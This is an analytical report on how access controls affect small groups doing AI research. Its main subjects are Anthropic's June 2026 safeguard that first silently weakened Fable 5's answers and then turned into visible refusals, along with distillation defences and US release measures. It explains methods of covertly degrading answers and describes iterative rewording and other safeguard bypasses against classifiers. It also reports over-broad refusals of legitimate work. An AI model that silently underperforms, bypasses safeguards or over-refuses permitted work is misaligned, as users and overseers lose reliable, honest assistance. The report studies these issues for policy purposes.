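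Wide access also helps auditors because more people might notice what a model can do. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 case that Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk from automated research. It found the evidence inadequate, partly because the staff survey was small and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. The lack of such reports is useful evidence because many people can use the model, and it would be almost no evidence if only Anthropic's staff could.

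Open weights make more research possible, because some research on how models work requires access to the parameters. They also let other researchers repeat a test exactly, without having to trust a company's account of it. Releasing the weights prevents the developer from monitoring users, but it also gives safety researchers more to study. They will usually be studying a model half a year or more behind the labs' best, and it may not share the newest models' problems.

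### Metrics that would show a shift

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics of how far AI is automating AI research and how well people can still oversee it. They designed these for frontier companies, but several could also show whether important work is moving to small groups.

| Metric | What it could show about small groups | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual fall in the computation needed for a fixed score | How much capability is coming within their reach | Independent researchers, using public models |
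| Surveys of researchers' AI use and productivity | Whether they report smaller gains than lab staff | Non-profits and the companies |
| Trials comparing people, AI and the two together | The actual uplift on research tasks | Non-profits and the companies |
| Distribution of computing between research, internal agents and customers | Whether labs keep a growing share of AI labour for themselves | Companies, reporting confidentially to governments |
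| Computing's share of research spending | Whether computing is replacing staff | Companies, or funders in the case of academics |

Independent organisations already do some of this, as METR did with its survey of technical workers. Chan and colleagues also think outsiders could estimate companies' headcounts and computing use from public sources.

A single metric can mislead. Suppose each of the example group's six researchers costs $10,000 a month and the server costs $20,000. Computing is then 25% of the group's spending. Adding $10,000 of API access raises that share to 33%, which seems to show growing automation. But an increase in the server's rent from $20,000 to $30,000 would also raise it to 33%, even if the group used no AI. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend looking at several metrics together.

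They acknowledge other weaknesses. Most of the metrics record automation that has already happened, so a warning may come too late to act on. Companies would collect much of the data themselves and might understate automation for fear of government intervention, so independent organisations would need to check the data. Progress could also depend on one task that only people can do. Automating that task might speed up research dramatically while hardly changing the metrics.

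Most of the missing data on small groups are in the providers' logs. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company could use an AI classifier to sort its internal agents' work by purpose. Providers could apply the same method to customer traffic to produce totals for outside AI research without identifying anyone, and governments could ask for those totals in confidence. The totals would leave out groups that run open weights on their own machines. For those groups, the most useful indicator is probably the fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed score, because independent researchers can calculate it without anyone's permission.

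## Anthropic's limits on help with building frontier models

Companies that sell access to frontier models can keep records of AI research done with them, and can also refuse to help with it. Anthropic began restricting such help in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. For about two days, the model gave weaker answers to certain requests with no notice to the user. Anthropic then replaced this with a visible restriction, which is still in use.

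### The concern behind the safeguard

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risks from its own models were low, with the caveat that it might speed up less careful developers. It did not try to measure this effect. One of its reasons for doubting that faster progress was harmful was that AI developed sooner would probably use methods similar to today's, which tend to avoid the kinds of training most likely to produce dangerous goals. The only countermeasure it singled out for more work was preventing distillation.

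By June, Anthropic had decided to restrict ordinary requests for help too. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) quotes the reason given in the first edition of Fable 5's system card, which was "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". In the same card, Anthropic concluded that the underlying model was not close to replacing its research staff and that AI had not doubled the company's pace of progress. Both can be true because a model can save a competitor's engineers weeks of work without being able to replace them. But the card's conclusions mean that Anthropic imposed the restriction before its models reached the company's own threshold for dangerous automation of research.

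### The hidden version

Anthropic's launch announcement on June 9 said that separate AI systems called classifiers would screen requests for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests, and Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened. A fourth subject, "frontier LLM development" (LLM stands for large language model), appeared only in the 319-page system card. The card's examples were pretraining pipelines, distributed (multi-machine) training infrastructure and AI chip design.

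Fable 5 would give weaker answers to questions about building frontier models, without notifying the user. Anthropic named three methods of weakening the answers, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay that reproduces the original passage.

Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. For example, the company could add an instruction that the user doesn't see, telling the model to answer only in general terms.

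A steering vector changes the model's internal calculations. At each stage of processing, the model represents a token as a long list of numbers, h. Developers can find another list, v, that corresponds to a particular behaviour. One way is to average the model's internal numbers over examples that show the behaviour, then subtract the average over examples that do not. While the model is running, they replace h with

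h + αv

where α sets how strongly, and in which direction, the change pushes the model.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In one common method, the developer replaces a large grid of parameters, W, with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million parameters. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain only 160,000. The extra parameters therefore take up little storage, and a company can switch them on only for flagged requests.

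Anthropic had difficulty weakening the model without disrupting it. It disclosed that early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning and signs of apparent distress. The version it launched did not increase those signs.

Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, but the effect on those organisations could still have been large. If they sent an average amount of traffic, they would account for less than 0.1% of the total, so the safeguard would have weakened the answers to roughly 30% or more of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, it would have weakened about 3% or more.

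### The visible version

The reaction was so hostile that Anthropic announced a change late on June 10, Understanding AI reported. The revised system card describes how Anthropic now handles flagged requests. In its apps, Opus 4.8 answers them, and the user sees which model replied. A program using the API gets a refusal with a category and a reason, unless the customer has arranged for another model to take over. Without that arrangement, a single flagged request could stop the example group's overnight experiment loop until morning.

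Few customers can have had much experience of the visible version before July, because of the export-control suspension.

Making the safeguard visible also made it less precise. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and so release the model quickly with very few false positives. Visible safeguards have to withstand people who test them for weaknesses.

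False positives are hard to avoid when the target is rare. Suppose 3 in 10,000 requests concern frontier model development. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others would flag about 13 requests in 10,000, of which 10 would be harmless.

### Why Anthropic restricted this help, and why it hid the restriction

Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. But contracts mainly restrain people who intend to honour them, and Anthropic was most concerned about people who don't. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that the company would struggle to identify competitors among the many AI developers who use Claude Code. A classifier avoids this problem because it can act on a request without knowing who sent it.

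Anthropic later gave a second reason. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users...* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them. Anthropic did not want Claude to erode that lead, for example by optimising chips that adversaries had developed. This is a reason to restrict help with chip design and low-level programming for particular chips, but it has little bearing on a university group that pretrains a small model on Nvidia hardware.

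The argument for secrecy is that visible refusals help attackers defeat classifiers. An attacker can reword a blocked request many times, note which versions get through, and build on those. The UK's AI Security Institute had published a method of this kind that worked against Anthropic's classifiers. If the model instead answers every request but answers some badly, the attacker has to judge the quality of each answer, which is much slower.

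The essay also points out a weakness in this argument. If hidden limits are harder to defeat, Anthropic had more reason to hide its limits on help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it had made those visible. Readers of the essay disagreed about whether secrecy would work. One expected Chinese developers to recognise the weakened answers within hours, while another doubted that anyone who had never seen the full-strength answers could easily tell the difference. A large developer could run the same task on several models and compare the results. Small groups are less able to afford such tests, so the secrecy might have misled them more than the competitors Anthropic had in mind.

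### Objections and Anthropic's replies

Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher, objected most strongly to the secrecy. In Interconnects, he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI". He asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI research as it had for the other subjects, and he took the difference as a sign that the company was protecting its market position. He also wrote that he could no longer trust the best model in his field.

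Anthropic conceded the point about secrecy and apologised, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust.

A related complaint was that users could not report a hidden safeguard's mistakes because they would not know about them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* notes that Anthropic had made earlier classifiers more precise partly because users complained about wrongly blocked requests. The company could also widen a hidden safeguard's scope without outsiders noticing. Making the safeguard visible largely answers this objection, but Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company warned of more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, described Fable 5's safeguards in general as "a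 little too trigger-happy for launch".

Critics also doubted that anyone could separate frontier development from other AI research. Much safety research involves training models or studying their internal workings, and uses the same code and vocabulary as capabilities work. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, suggested that the limits would obstruct people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic replied that the limits "do not affect the vast majority of coding and ML work".

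Neyshabur's example seems overstated for this safeguard, because most medical research does not involve building frontier language models. Fable 5's separate biology safeguard is much more likely to interfere with such research. But Anthropic's reply gives little reassurance to a group that studies pretraining, because a loop like Karpathy's autoresearch does on a tiny scale what the safeguard is meant to prevent on a large one.

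The remaining objection concerned power. Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation and a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype meant to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the non-profit research group fast.ai, complained that Anthropic used its best model for frontier research while denying others that use. Howard proposed instead that the leading lab should stop using its top model for frontier AI work and that everyone else should have access to it. Howard thought the frontier would then stop advancing.

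That conclusion does not follow. "Everyone else" includes OpenAI and Google, which have the computing power to advance the frontier with whatever help they get from the model. But Howard is right about the imbalance. Anthropic's own researchers could use the same model without this restriction, so the safeguard widened the gap in model access, whatever Anthropic's motive.

Anthropic defended the restriction itself, citing national security and describing its ban on developing competing models as standard in the industry. Willison wanted it to drop the restriction entirely. The company's motives are hard to separate, because limiting competitors serves both its safety argument and its commercial interests. It had also filed confidentially to go public earlier that month. Still, the secrecy drew criticism even from safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic, and it damaged the company's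 credibility with them.

### What outside researchers experienced

The hidden limits first affected safety research by creating uncertainty. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes conversations with many of the writer's friends in the field during the first day. Almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the limits, so they were very reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. A safeguard aimed at 0.03% of traffic can slow far more research than it targets if people in neighbouring fields stop trusting the model's answers.

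Later reports are conflicting anecdotes from individual users in online discussions. One user said that Fable 5 blocked anything involving pretraining, even for toy models, but then checked and found they had made only a few attempts. The blocked request asked the model to update some code, list unfinished work and discuss an unusual model design. Fable 5 still blocked it without the sentence that named a particular design. The user had switched to Fable 5 in the middle of a long conversation with an Opus model, so something earlier in the conversation may have caused the block. The user gave up on Fable 5 for such work, partly for fear that it would silently weaken the answers it did give.

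Another user had no trouble using about two million tokens to work on GPT-2, several other small language models and a model design of their own, but had taken care to word requests neutrally. A third reported that Opus 4.8 took over during a check of possibly faulty mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The work was good enough that the user would not have noticed the switch without being notified.

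Users cannot always tell which safeguard has stopped them. An AI strategy researcher reported being blocked fairly often while reviewing documents, and suspected that the biology classifier had caused some of the blocks. More systematic evidence is also ambiguous. For example, several safeguards could have caused Fable 5's frequent refusals in TasteVal.

Anthropic's own tests show how much all the safeguards together can lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding agents, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safety refusal, after which Opus 4.8 finished the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for the less restricted Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone. The safeguards removed about 70% of the new model's lead over Opus 4.8. Cybersecurity tasks may well account for most of the refusals. On SWE-bench Pro, which consists of ordinary software problems, Fable 5 scored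 80% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, so the safeguards made almost no difference.

Evaluators have had different levels of access. In the summer of 2026, Apollo Research did not have a version of Fable 5 without the AI research classifiers, according to a comment on its behalf. A METR researcher wrote informally that always working under Fable's safeguards would seriously impair METR's ability to measure how well models do AI research. METR had said publicly that OpenAI gave it GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards for pre-release tests. METR did not get employee-like access at Anthropic until October.

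Such arrangements mainly help evaluators study a model. Under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, developers should likewise give evaluation teams, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. Neither arrangement helps a safety group that wants to use the model as a coding assistant in its own research. Anthropic has set up programmes that give vetted biologists and security researchers looser limits, but does not appear to have announced one for AI researchers.

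### Whether later Claude models keep the safeguard

The safeguard continues in Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists frontier LLM development among the restricted subjects for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, though the introduction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 mentions only biology and cybersecurity as examples.

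The examples have changed since June. The page still lists distributed training infrastructure and chip design, but no longer lists pretraining pipelines. It now includes developing kernels for "certain non-standard chips", which fits the company's concern about adversaries' hardware. The examples are not a complete list, so pretraining code may still trigger the safeguard. If the scope has narrowed, that helps small groups, which pretrain toy models far more often than they program unusual chips.

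The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored notes, so a group could trigger a block by giving its agent a paper about large training clusters. In the apps, the conversation stays with the Opus model after a switch unless the user changes it back. For customers who set up fallback in the API, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. An experiment loop that runs a trial every five minutes could complete 12 with that model before returning to Fable.

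Anthropic also charges for refused requests in this category, even when the model has written nothing, to discourage people from probing the safeguard on a large scale. At Fable 5.2's price, a refused request with 100,000 tokens of new text costs 80 cents. The charge is a nuisance to a small group but will hardly deter a rich developer, since 10,000 probes of 1,000 tokens each would cost only $80. Anthropic justifies the charge partly by its finding, as of September, that this category has among the fewest false positives.

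Users lose less from fallback than they did in June because the substitute model is better. Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, now answers flagged requests about frontier development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 rates its AI research ability as comparable to that of Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5. A Fable 5 user whose request goes to Opus 5 should lose very little. A Fable 5.2 user probably loses more, since Opus 5 is three and a half months older than Fable 5.2. But Opus 5 outperformed the best human expert and the open-weight models in TasteVal.

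The safeguard may also apply to some Opus models. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for API customers, describes a refusal category called "frontier_llm" and warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it. The guide covers Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as well as Fable models, but Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks, which is consistent with such a limit but doesn't prove that the limit was the cause.

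### OpenAI and Google

Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have announced an equivalent safeguard. In June, Understanding AI wrote that even after the change, Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later did well on TasteVal's AI research tasks, so OpenAI evidently does not block all such work. But each task used one chip, so the results give little evidence of how OpenAI's models respond to requests for help with a large training cluster.

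Anthropic describes such bans in terms of service as standard, but its competitors may not enforce theirs with a classifier as Anthropic does. They could also be limiting help without saying so. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's hidden limits from its system card, and would have had difficulty detecting them from the model's answers alone.

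## Other access controls and what each would stop

Anthropic's limits on help with frontier development apply to individual requests. Companies and governments can also control who becomes a customer, when a model goes on sale, who rents chips and whether a developer publishes its weights. Most of these controls exist to prevent cyberattacks, biological weapons or copying by Chinese competitors. Any effect on small groups' AI research is largely incidental, so a control can work as intended and still do little to limit how much models speed up that research.

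### Terms, identity and location

Terms of service are the easiest control to impose. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers from using their models to develop competing ones. The terms let the company close an account or sue, and they discourage people who have a reputation or an employer to protect, but they don't block any requests. Stanford's non-commercial licence for Alpaca suggests that academics take such terms seriously. The terms matter less for coding help, since a group that asks an agent to debug a nanochat run isn't really developing a competitor to Claude.

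Some large developers seem harder to discourage. In a joint warning, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, in breach of the providers' terms. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' AI strategy. This is a much stronger claim than that of Nathan Lambert and Epoch AI, who considered distillation useful but not decisive.

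Identity checks make it harder to open accounts under false names. After the campaigns it reported in February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudulent accounts had most often come through those routes. Honest small groups use the same routes, so they have to do much of the extra paperwork. The checks establish only who the customer is, so a university team with a real address will pass regardless of what it plans to do with the model.

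Limits by region or ownership exclude whole classes of customers. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Developers who obey such a limit can't use the model at all, whether for coding or for generating data. But Anthropic found one resale network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, so the limits evidently do more to raise the price of access for a rich developer than to prevent it.

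### Defences against distillation

Distillation classifiers look for signs of a campaign, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts that all exercise one skill. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers obtain by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same result as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. This is the best evidence in this section that a control has an effect, although Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Google also disrupted distillation attempts, according to The Hacker News (2026).

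A defence against industrial campaigns may hardly affect a small group. Epoch estimated that MiniMax's alleged campaign produced about 100 billion tokens. A 99% cut would still leave one billion, but *s1* needed only 1,000 examples. At 5,000 tokens each, those examples would total five million tokens, so one billion would be 200 times as much.

Rate limits have the same problem. The example group runs 1,250 agent sessions a month at 100 steps each, which comes to 125,000 requests. The *s1* team collected answers to 59,029 questions before choosing its 1,000. A monthly cap low enough to stop the *s1* project would also cut the group's ordinary coding by more than half.

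Classifiers also block some legitimate requests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a false positive rate below 0.1% and adds that customers may have to pay for requests that Anthropic wrongly blocks. If the rate were exactly 0.1% per request and errors were random, a session of 100 requests would have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of at least one wrongful block. Errors probably cluster in unusual work, so most groups would see fewer wrongful blocks than this and some would see many more.

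Hiding a model's reasoning removes the most valuable training data without blocking anyone, since customers still get the answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. Raoof and colleagues got weak results with GPT-5.3-Codex as a teacher, which is consistent with this effect, though the teachers differed in other ways too. The protection is imperfect. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort, under way by early July 2026, to extract hidden reasoning without breaking into the company's systems.

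Researchers are also trying to make visible reasoning useless for training. An early method, antidistillation sampling, changes how the teacher picks each token. In simplified form, it replaces the teacher's score for a candidate token with

adjusted score = teacher's score − λ × estimated value of the token for training a student

where λ sets the strength of the defence. The teacher then prefers tokens that still make sense to it but would teach a student less. Estimating the training value requires running a second model during generation, which adds cost. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) avoids this by training a small add-on to the teacher beforehand.

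*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) instead tests rewriting the reasoning after the teacher has produced it. In its experiments, this reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, with larger reductions for stronger students. The same approach can plant a watermark, a statistical pattern that the student learns and the teacher's owner can later detect. A watermark doesn't prevent training, but it can supply evidence against a company that sells the student. The owner can't detect it if a group never lets anyone else query its model.

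Legitimate users may get worse reasoning too. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, 2026) notes that earlier defences left incoherent or repetitive passages even when the final answer was right. Such passages undermine users' trust and reveal the defence. Hartman's alternative changes only the sentences that most influence the answer. It worked on teacher models of 7 and 12 billion parameters and student models of 1 to 3 billion, so its effect on frontier models is unknown.

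### Delayed and selective release

A company can delay a model's release, give the model only to chosen partners or never release it. These controls don't depend on the company judging requests or customers correctly, because excluded groups can't send the model any requests. In 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to chosen partners, and everyone else waited about two months for a comparable model, Fable 5.

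TasteVal gives a rough idea of how far a delay in access would set outsiders back. The best models' efficiency with experiment compute has doubled about every three months. If that continues, outsiders' agents would be about 79% as efficient as the lab's with a one-month delay, 63% with a two-month delay, and 25% with a six-month delay.

A delay by one company has this effect only if its competitors aren't selling anything as good. When Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days in June, customers could still use Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A delay that applied to every leading company would be much more effective, but only governments could impose one.

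### The US government's measures in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order asks developers to let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It did not define that term, but called for a classified benchmarking process to identify such models by their cyber capabilities. The ability to do AI research is therefore not a criterion, though a model that writes excellent training code will often also be good at finding software flaws.

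Participation is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline, the definition is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from accessing them. According to the Center for AI Safety, this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

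The government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that much weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the incident, but the comparison is the right one to make, because withdrawing a model achieves little if other available models can do the same.

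Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls this a fragile truce. To settle the dispute, which was about hacking, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which makes the model slightly less useful for writing training code.

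On June 26, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without an order. By July 8 it had approval for a broad launch. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them, though no statute gives it that power. The Foundation for American Innovation had reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

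The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence, and OpenAI agreed to the request. Conner answers that no company can treat such a request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but it rests on two cases in the same month, one in which a company was compelled and one in which a company complied. The description fits a few companies whose models worry the government because of cyber risks. There is no sign that a small group needs permission to release anything.

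Outsiders cannot check how the system works. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In his October analysis for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters to testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then withheld key documents from the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement reached in September after a lawsuit.

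Nationality rules would be especially awkward for academic groups, which often include foreign students. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to identify their AI users. If similar export controls returned and providers could enforce them person by person, members of the example group might have to use two different models for some of their work, depending on their nationality.

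### Customer checks by cloud providers

A company that rents out chips can verify its customers' identities, look for signs of large training runs and report what it finds. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies do this for foreign customers whose models might assist cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule a year later, when President Trump rescinded the AI order that part of it was based on. Cloud companies exchange some information voluntarily. For example, Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with them because distillers also reach Claude through cloud platforms.

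There is little evidence of what checks on customers who rent chips achieve, and any check based on size would miss small groups. A provider that reviewed only customers with more than 1,000 chips would miss the example group, which uses eight, and even a group with 300. Lowering the limit to eight would mean reviewing a great many ordinary businesses and university departments. The provider also can't easily tell what a customer's program is doing without inspecting private data, and it wouldn't know about a group that owns its server.

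Unlike checks on models, checks on chips can still work after a developer has published its weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of such models, but only at the right chokepoints. Large clusters are a plausible chokepoint because the biggest open models need dozens of chips to run efficiently. No such check would stop someone from running a 27-billion-parameter model on a gaming graphics card.

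### The decision to publish weights

An API provider can admit a hospital and exclude a criminal, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers of open models set their limit at a lower level of dangerous capability. They sort models into three zones. Developers may publish green models with ordinary precautions and should suspend the release of red ones. For yellow models, developers should use staged release, give access to vetted researchers or sell access through an API while they decide whether to publish the weights.

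Z.ai, which helped write the framework, released GLM-5.3 in this way. Vetted security partners tested the model first, broader access and an API followed, and the weights came last. This schedule gives defenders some time to prepare, but it only delays access for small AI research groups.

The framework's strongest technical safeguard, filtering hazardous material out of the training data, would not work for AI research. Tse and colleagues favour it because nobody can easily reactivate a skill that a model never learned. A developer can remove a good deal of virology without harming the rest of the model. But the knowledge needed to speed up AI research is ordinary programming, statistics and machine learning, and a model without it would be of little use to most customers. Refusals added after training don't last, since anyone with the weights can remove them with further training.

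The remaining option is not to publish the weights. Large American companies mostly choose this for their best models, while Moonshot and Z.ai do not. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could enforce a ban on open-weight models, and what a ban would mean for countries that want AI they control. A ban would have to cover several countries to stop new releases, and it could not recall old ones. If all publication ended today, outsiders would still have K3.1 Pro. It is about half a year behind the best public models now and would be a year and a half behind them by December 2027 if those models kept improving at the same pace.

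### Trusted access and the missing programme for AI research

Under trusted access, a company checks who an applicant is and what the work involves, then loosens its safety classifiers for that customer only. OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program, both for people who defend computer systems.

Biology shows why companies need such exemptions. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, mostly by allowing everyday health and educational questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology. No classifier can fully solve this, because developing a vaccine may involve growing the same pathogen that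 a weapon would use, so the company has to know something about the person asking. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now gives professionals versions of Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser limits on biology.

Neither company appears to offer an equivalent for AI research, so a safety group that wants Fable 5 to write its pretraining code has no programme to apply to.

Vetting applicants is difficult partly because their intentions matter less in AI research than in biology. A biology programme tries to separate people who would cure a disease from people who would spread one. Anthropic is concerned about AI research accelerating, and a well-meaning group that publishes a better training method adds to that acceleration too. The company would also be judging applications from possible competitors.

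A group's computing power might be a better test for an exemption than its intentions. A group with only eight chips cannot build a frontier model, whatever code Claude writes for it. An exemption could therefore require proof of limited computing power, with the provider's usual logs as a check. A small group could still discover a method that larger developers then adopt, but the present safeguard does not reliably prevent that either.

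### What each control does to the three channels

The table judges the effect on a small group that obeys the rules and wants to use the controlled model.

| Control | Coding help | Experiment loops | Generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms against competing models | Little: most research code serves no rival product | Little: tuning a toy model hardly competes | Some: careful groups avoid teachers whose terms forbid it |
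| Identity checks | Little: an honest group passes | Little: one verified account is enough | Little: small datasets don't need many accounts |
| Regional and ownership limits | Strong in excluded places: the group loses the agent | Strong there: a loop needs continuous access | Some there: published datasets remain available |
| Distillation classifiers | Little: only mistaken blocks | Some: one block can halt an unattended run | Mixed: strong for large volumes, weak for 1,000 examples |
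| Hidden reasoning | Little: the group needs the code | Little: the agent still sees its own results | Strong for that teacher: the student has less to imitate |
| Rate limits | Little at normal volumes | Some: many parallel loops would reach the limit | Little: useful datasets can be smaller than a month's coding |
| Delay | Some: the group keeps an older agent | Strong: efficiency has doubled every three months | Little: the newest teacher is often not the best |
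| Chosen partners or no release | Strong: the gap lasts until rivals catch up | Strong, for the same reason | Little: open teachers work well |
| Cloud customer checks | None: API coding needs no rented chips | Little: eight chips attract no attention | Little: fine-tuning can take only a few chip-hours |
| Unpublished weights | Some: closed agents are better anyway | Some: the group can't run loops on its own machines | Strong: the group loses its best teachers |

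The controls designed for generated data mostly protect closed models, and small groups can get equally good data from open ones. Access controls would affect experiment loops more, because the value of these loops depends heavily on having a recent model.

### Concealed groups, open groups and the fallback

A group that wants to hide its work can run an open-weight model on its own server, where a closed model's terms of service, identity checks, classifiers and rate limits don't apply. At most, these controls deny the group whatever advantage the best closed model has over the open one.

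METR's pilot suggests how large that difference might be, since participants were 1.8 times slower with an older model than with Fable 5. Suppose switching to an open model divides a small group's labour gain by the same factor, from 3 to 1.67. In the production function used earlier, the group's research speed-up then falls from 1.5 to 1.25 if labour and compute are complements, and from 1.9 to 1.3 if they are substitutes. The group would do 17% to 30% less research than with the closed model. The loss would be larger for work that depends on agents choosing experiments well, where GLM-5.3 was about a quarter as efficient as Opus 5.5.

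Controls on customers and requests would matter much more if there were no usable open model. A concealed group would then have to risk using an API account, which leaves logs, or give up the whole speed-up. The effect of these controls therefore depends on what Moonshot, Z.ai and a few other companies publish. The controls will achieve more if open-weight models fall further behind the frontier.

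Identity checks, usage terms and blocks mostly burden groups that work openly. These groups give their real names, read the terms, are held up by mistaken blocks and can't easily move to a private server if a university or funder has approved a particular provider. Withholding a model or its weights slows concealed and open groups alike, so it is the most effective control against concealed work but also hinders everyone else the most.

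### Costs for safety research, competition and outside scrutiny

Safety researchers need models both as assistants and as subjects to study. Research on controlling AI systems often involves asking a model to attack a test environment, so classifiers meant to block cyberattacks can interfere with it. Some researchers have described this as a serious obstacle. When developers hide a model's reasoning, it is harder to study whether the model's stated reasoning matches what it does.

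Letting outsiders fine-tune a model or inspect its internals may become less risky. Large labs have reasons to build systems that are safe even when an employee is untrustworthy, and the same systems would reduce the risk of giving outsiders this access. But the labs are not obliged to offer it.

Klaassen (2026) points out in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* that Washington calls it fair use when American labs train on the world's writing and an attack when Chinese labs train on American models' output. This objection is strong against a blanket ban on learning from a model's answers, but weaker against measures that target fake accounts, because buying a service under a false identity is objectionable whatever the buyer does with it. Legitimate and adversarial use are also difficult to separate in practice. Erik Cambria, a professor of AI in Singapore cited by TechInformed, called the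 boundary "often blurry" because American labs distil models too.

If one company's rules are too restrictive, a small group can buy access from another. Small groups would be hurt more if all the leading companies adopted similar terms, or if the government's list of trusted partners determined who gets each new model first. Established companies with critical software would be near the top of such a list, as they were for Project Glasswing, and a six-person research group probably wouldn't be on it.

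Restricted release also makes the labs' claims harder to test, because fewer people can try the model. Government testing could partly make up for this if the results were public. According to the Center for AI Safety, administration officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations.
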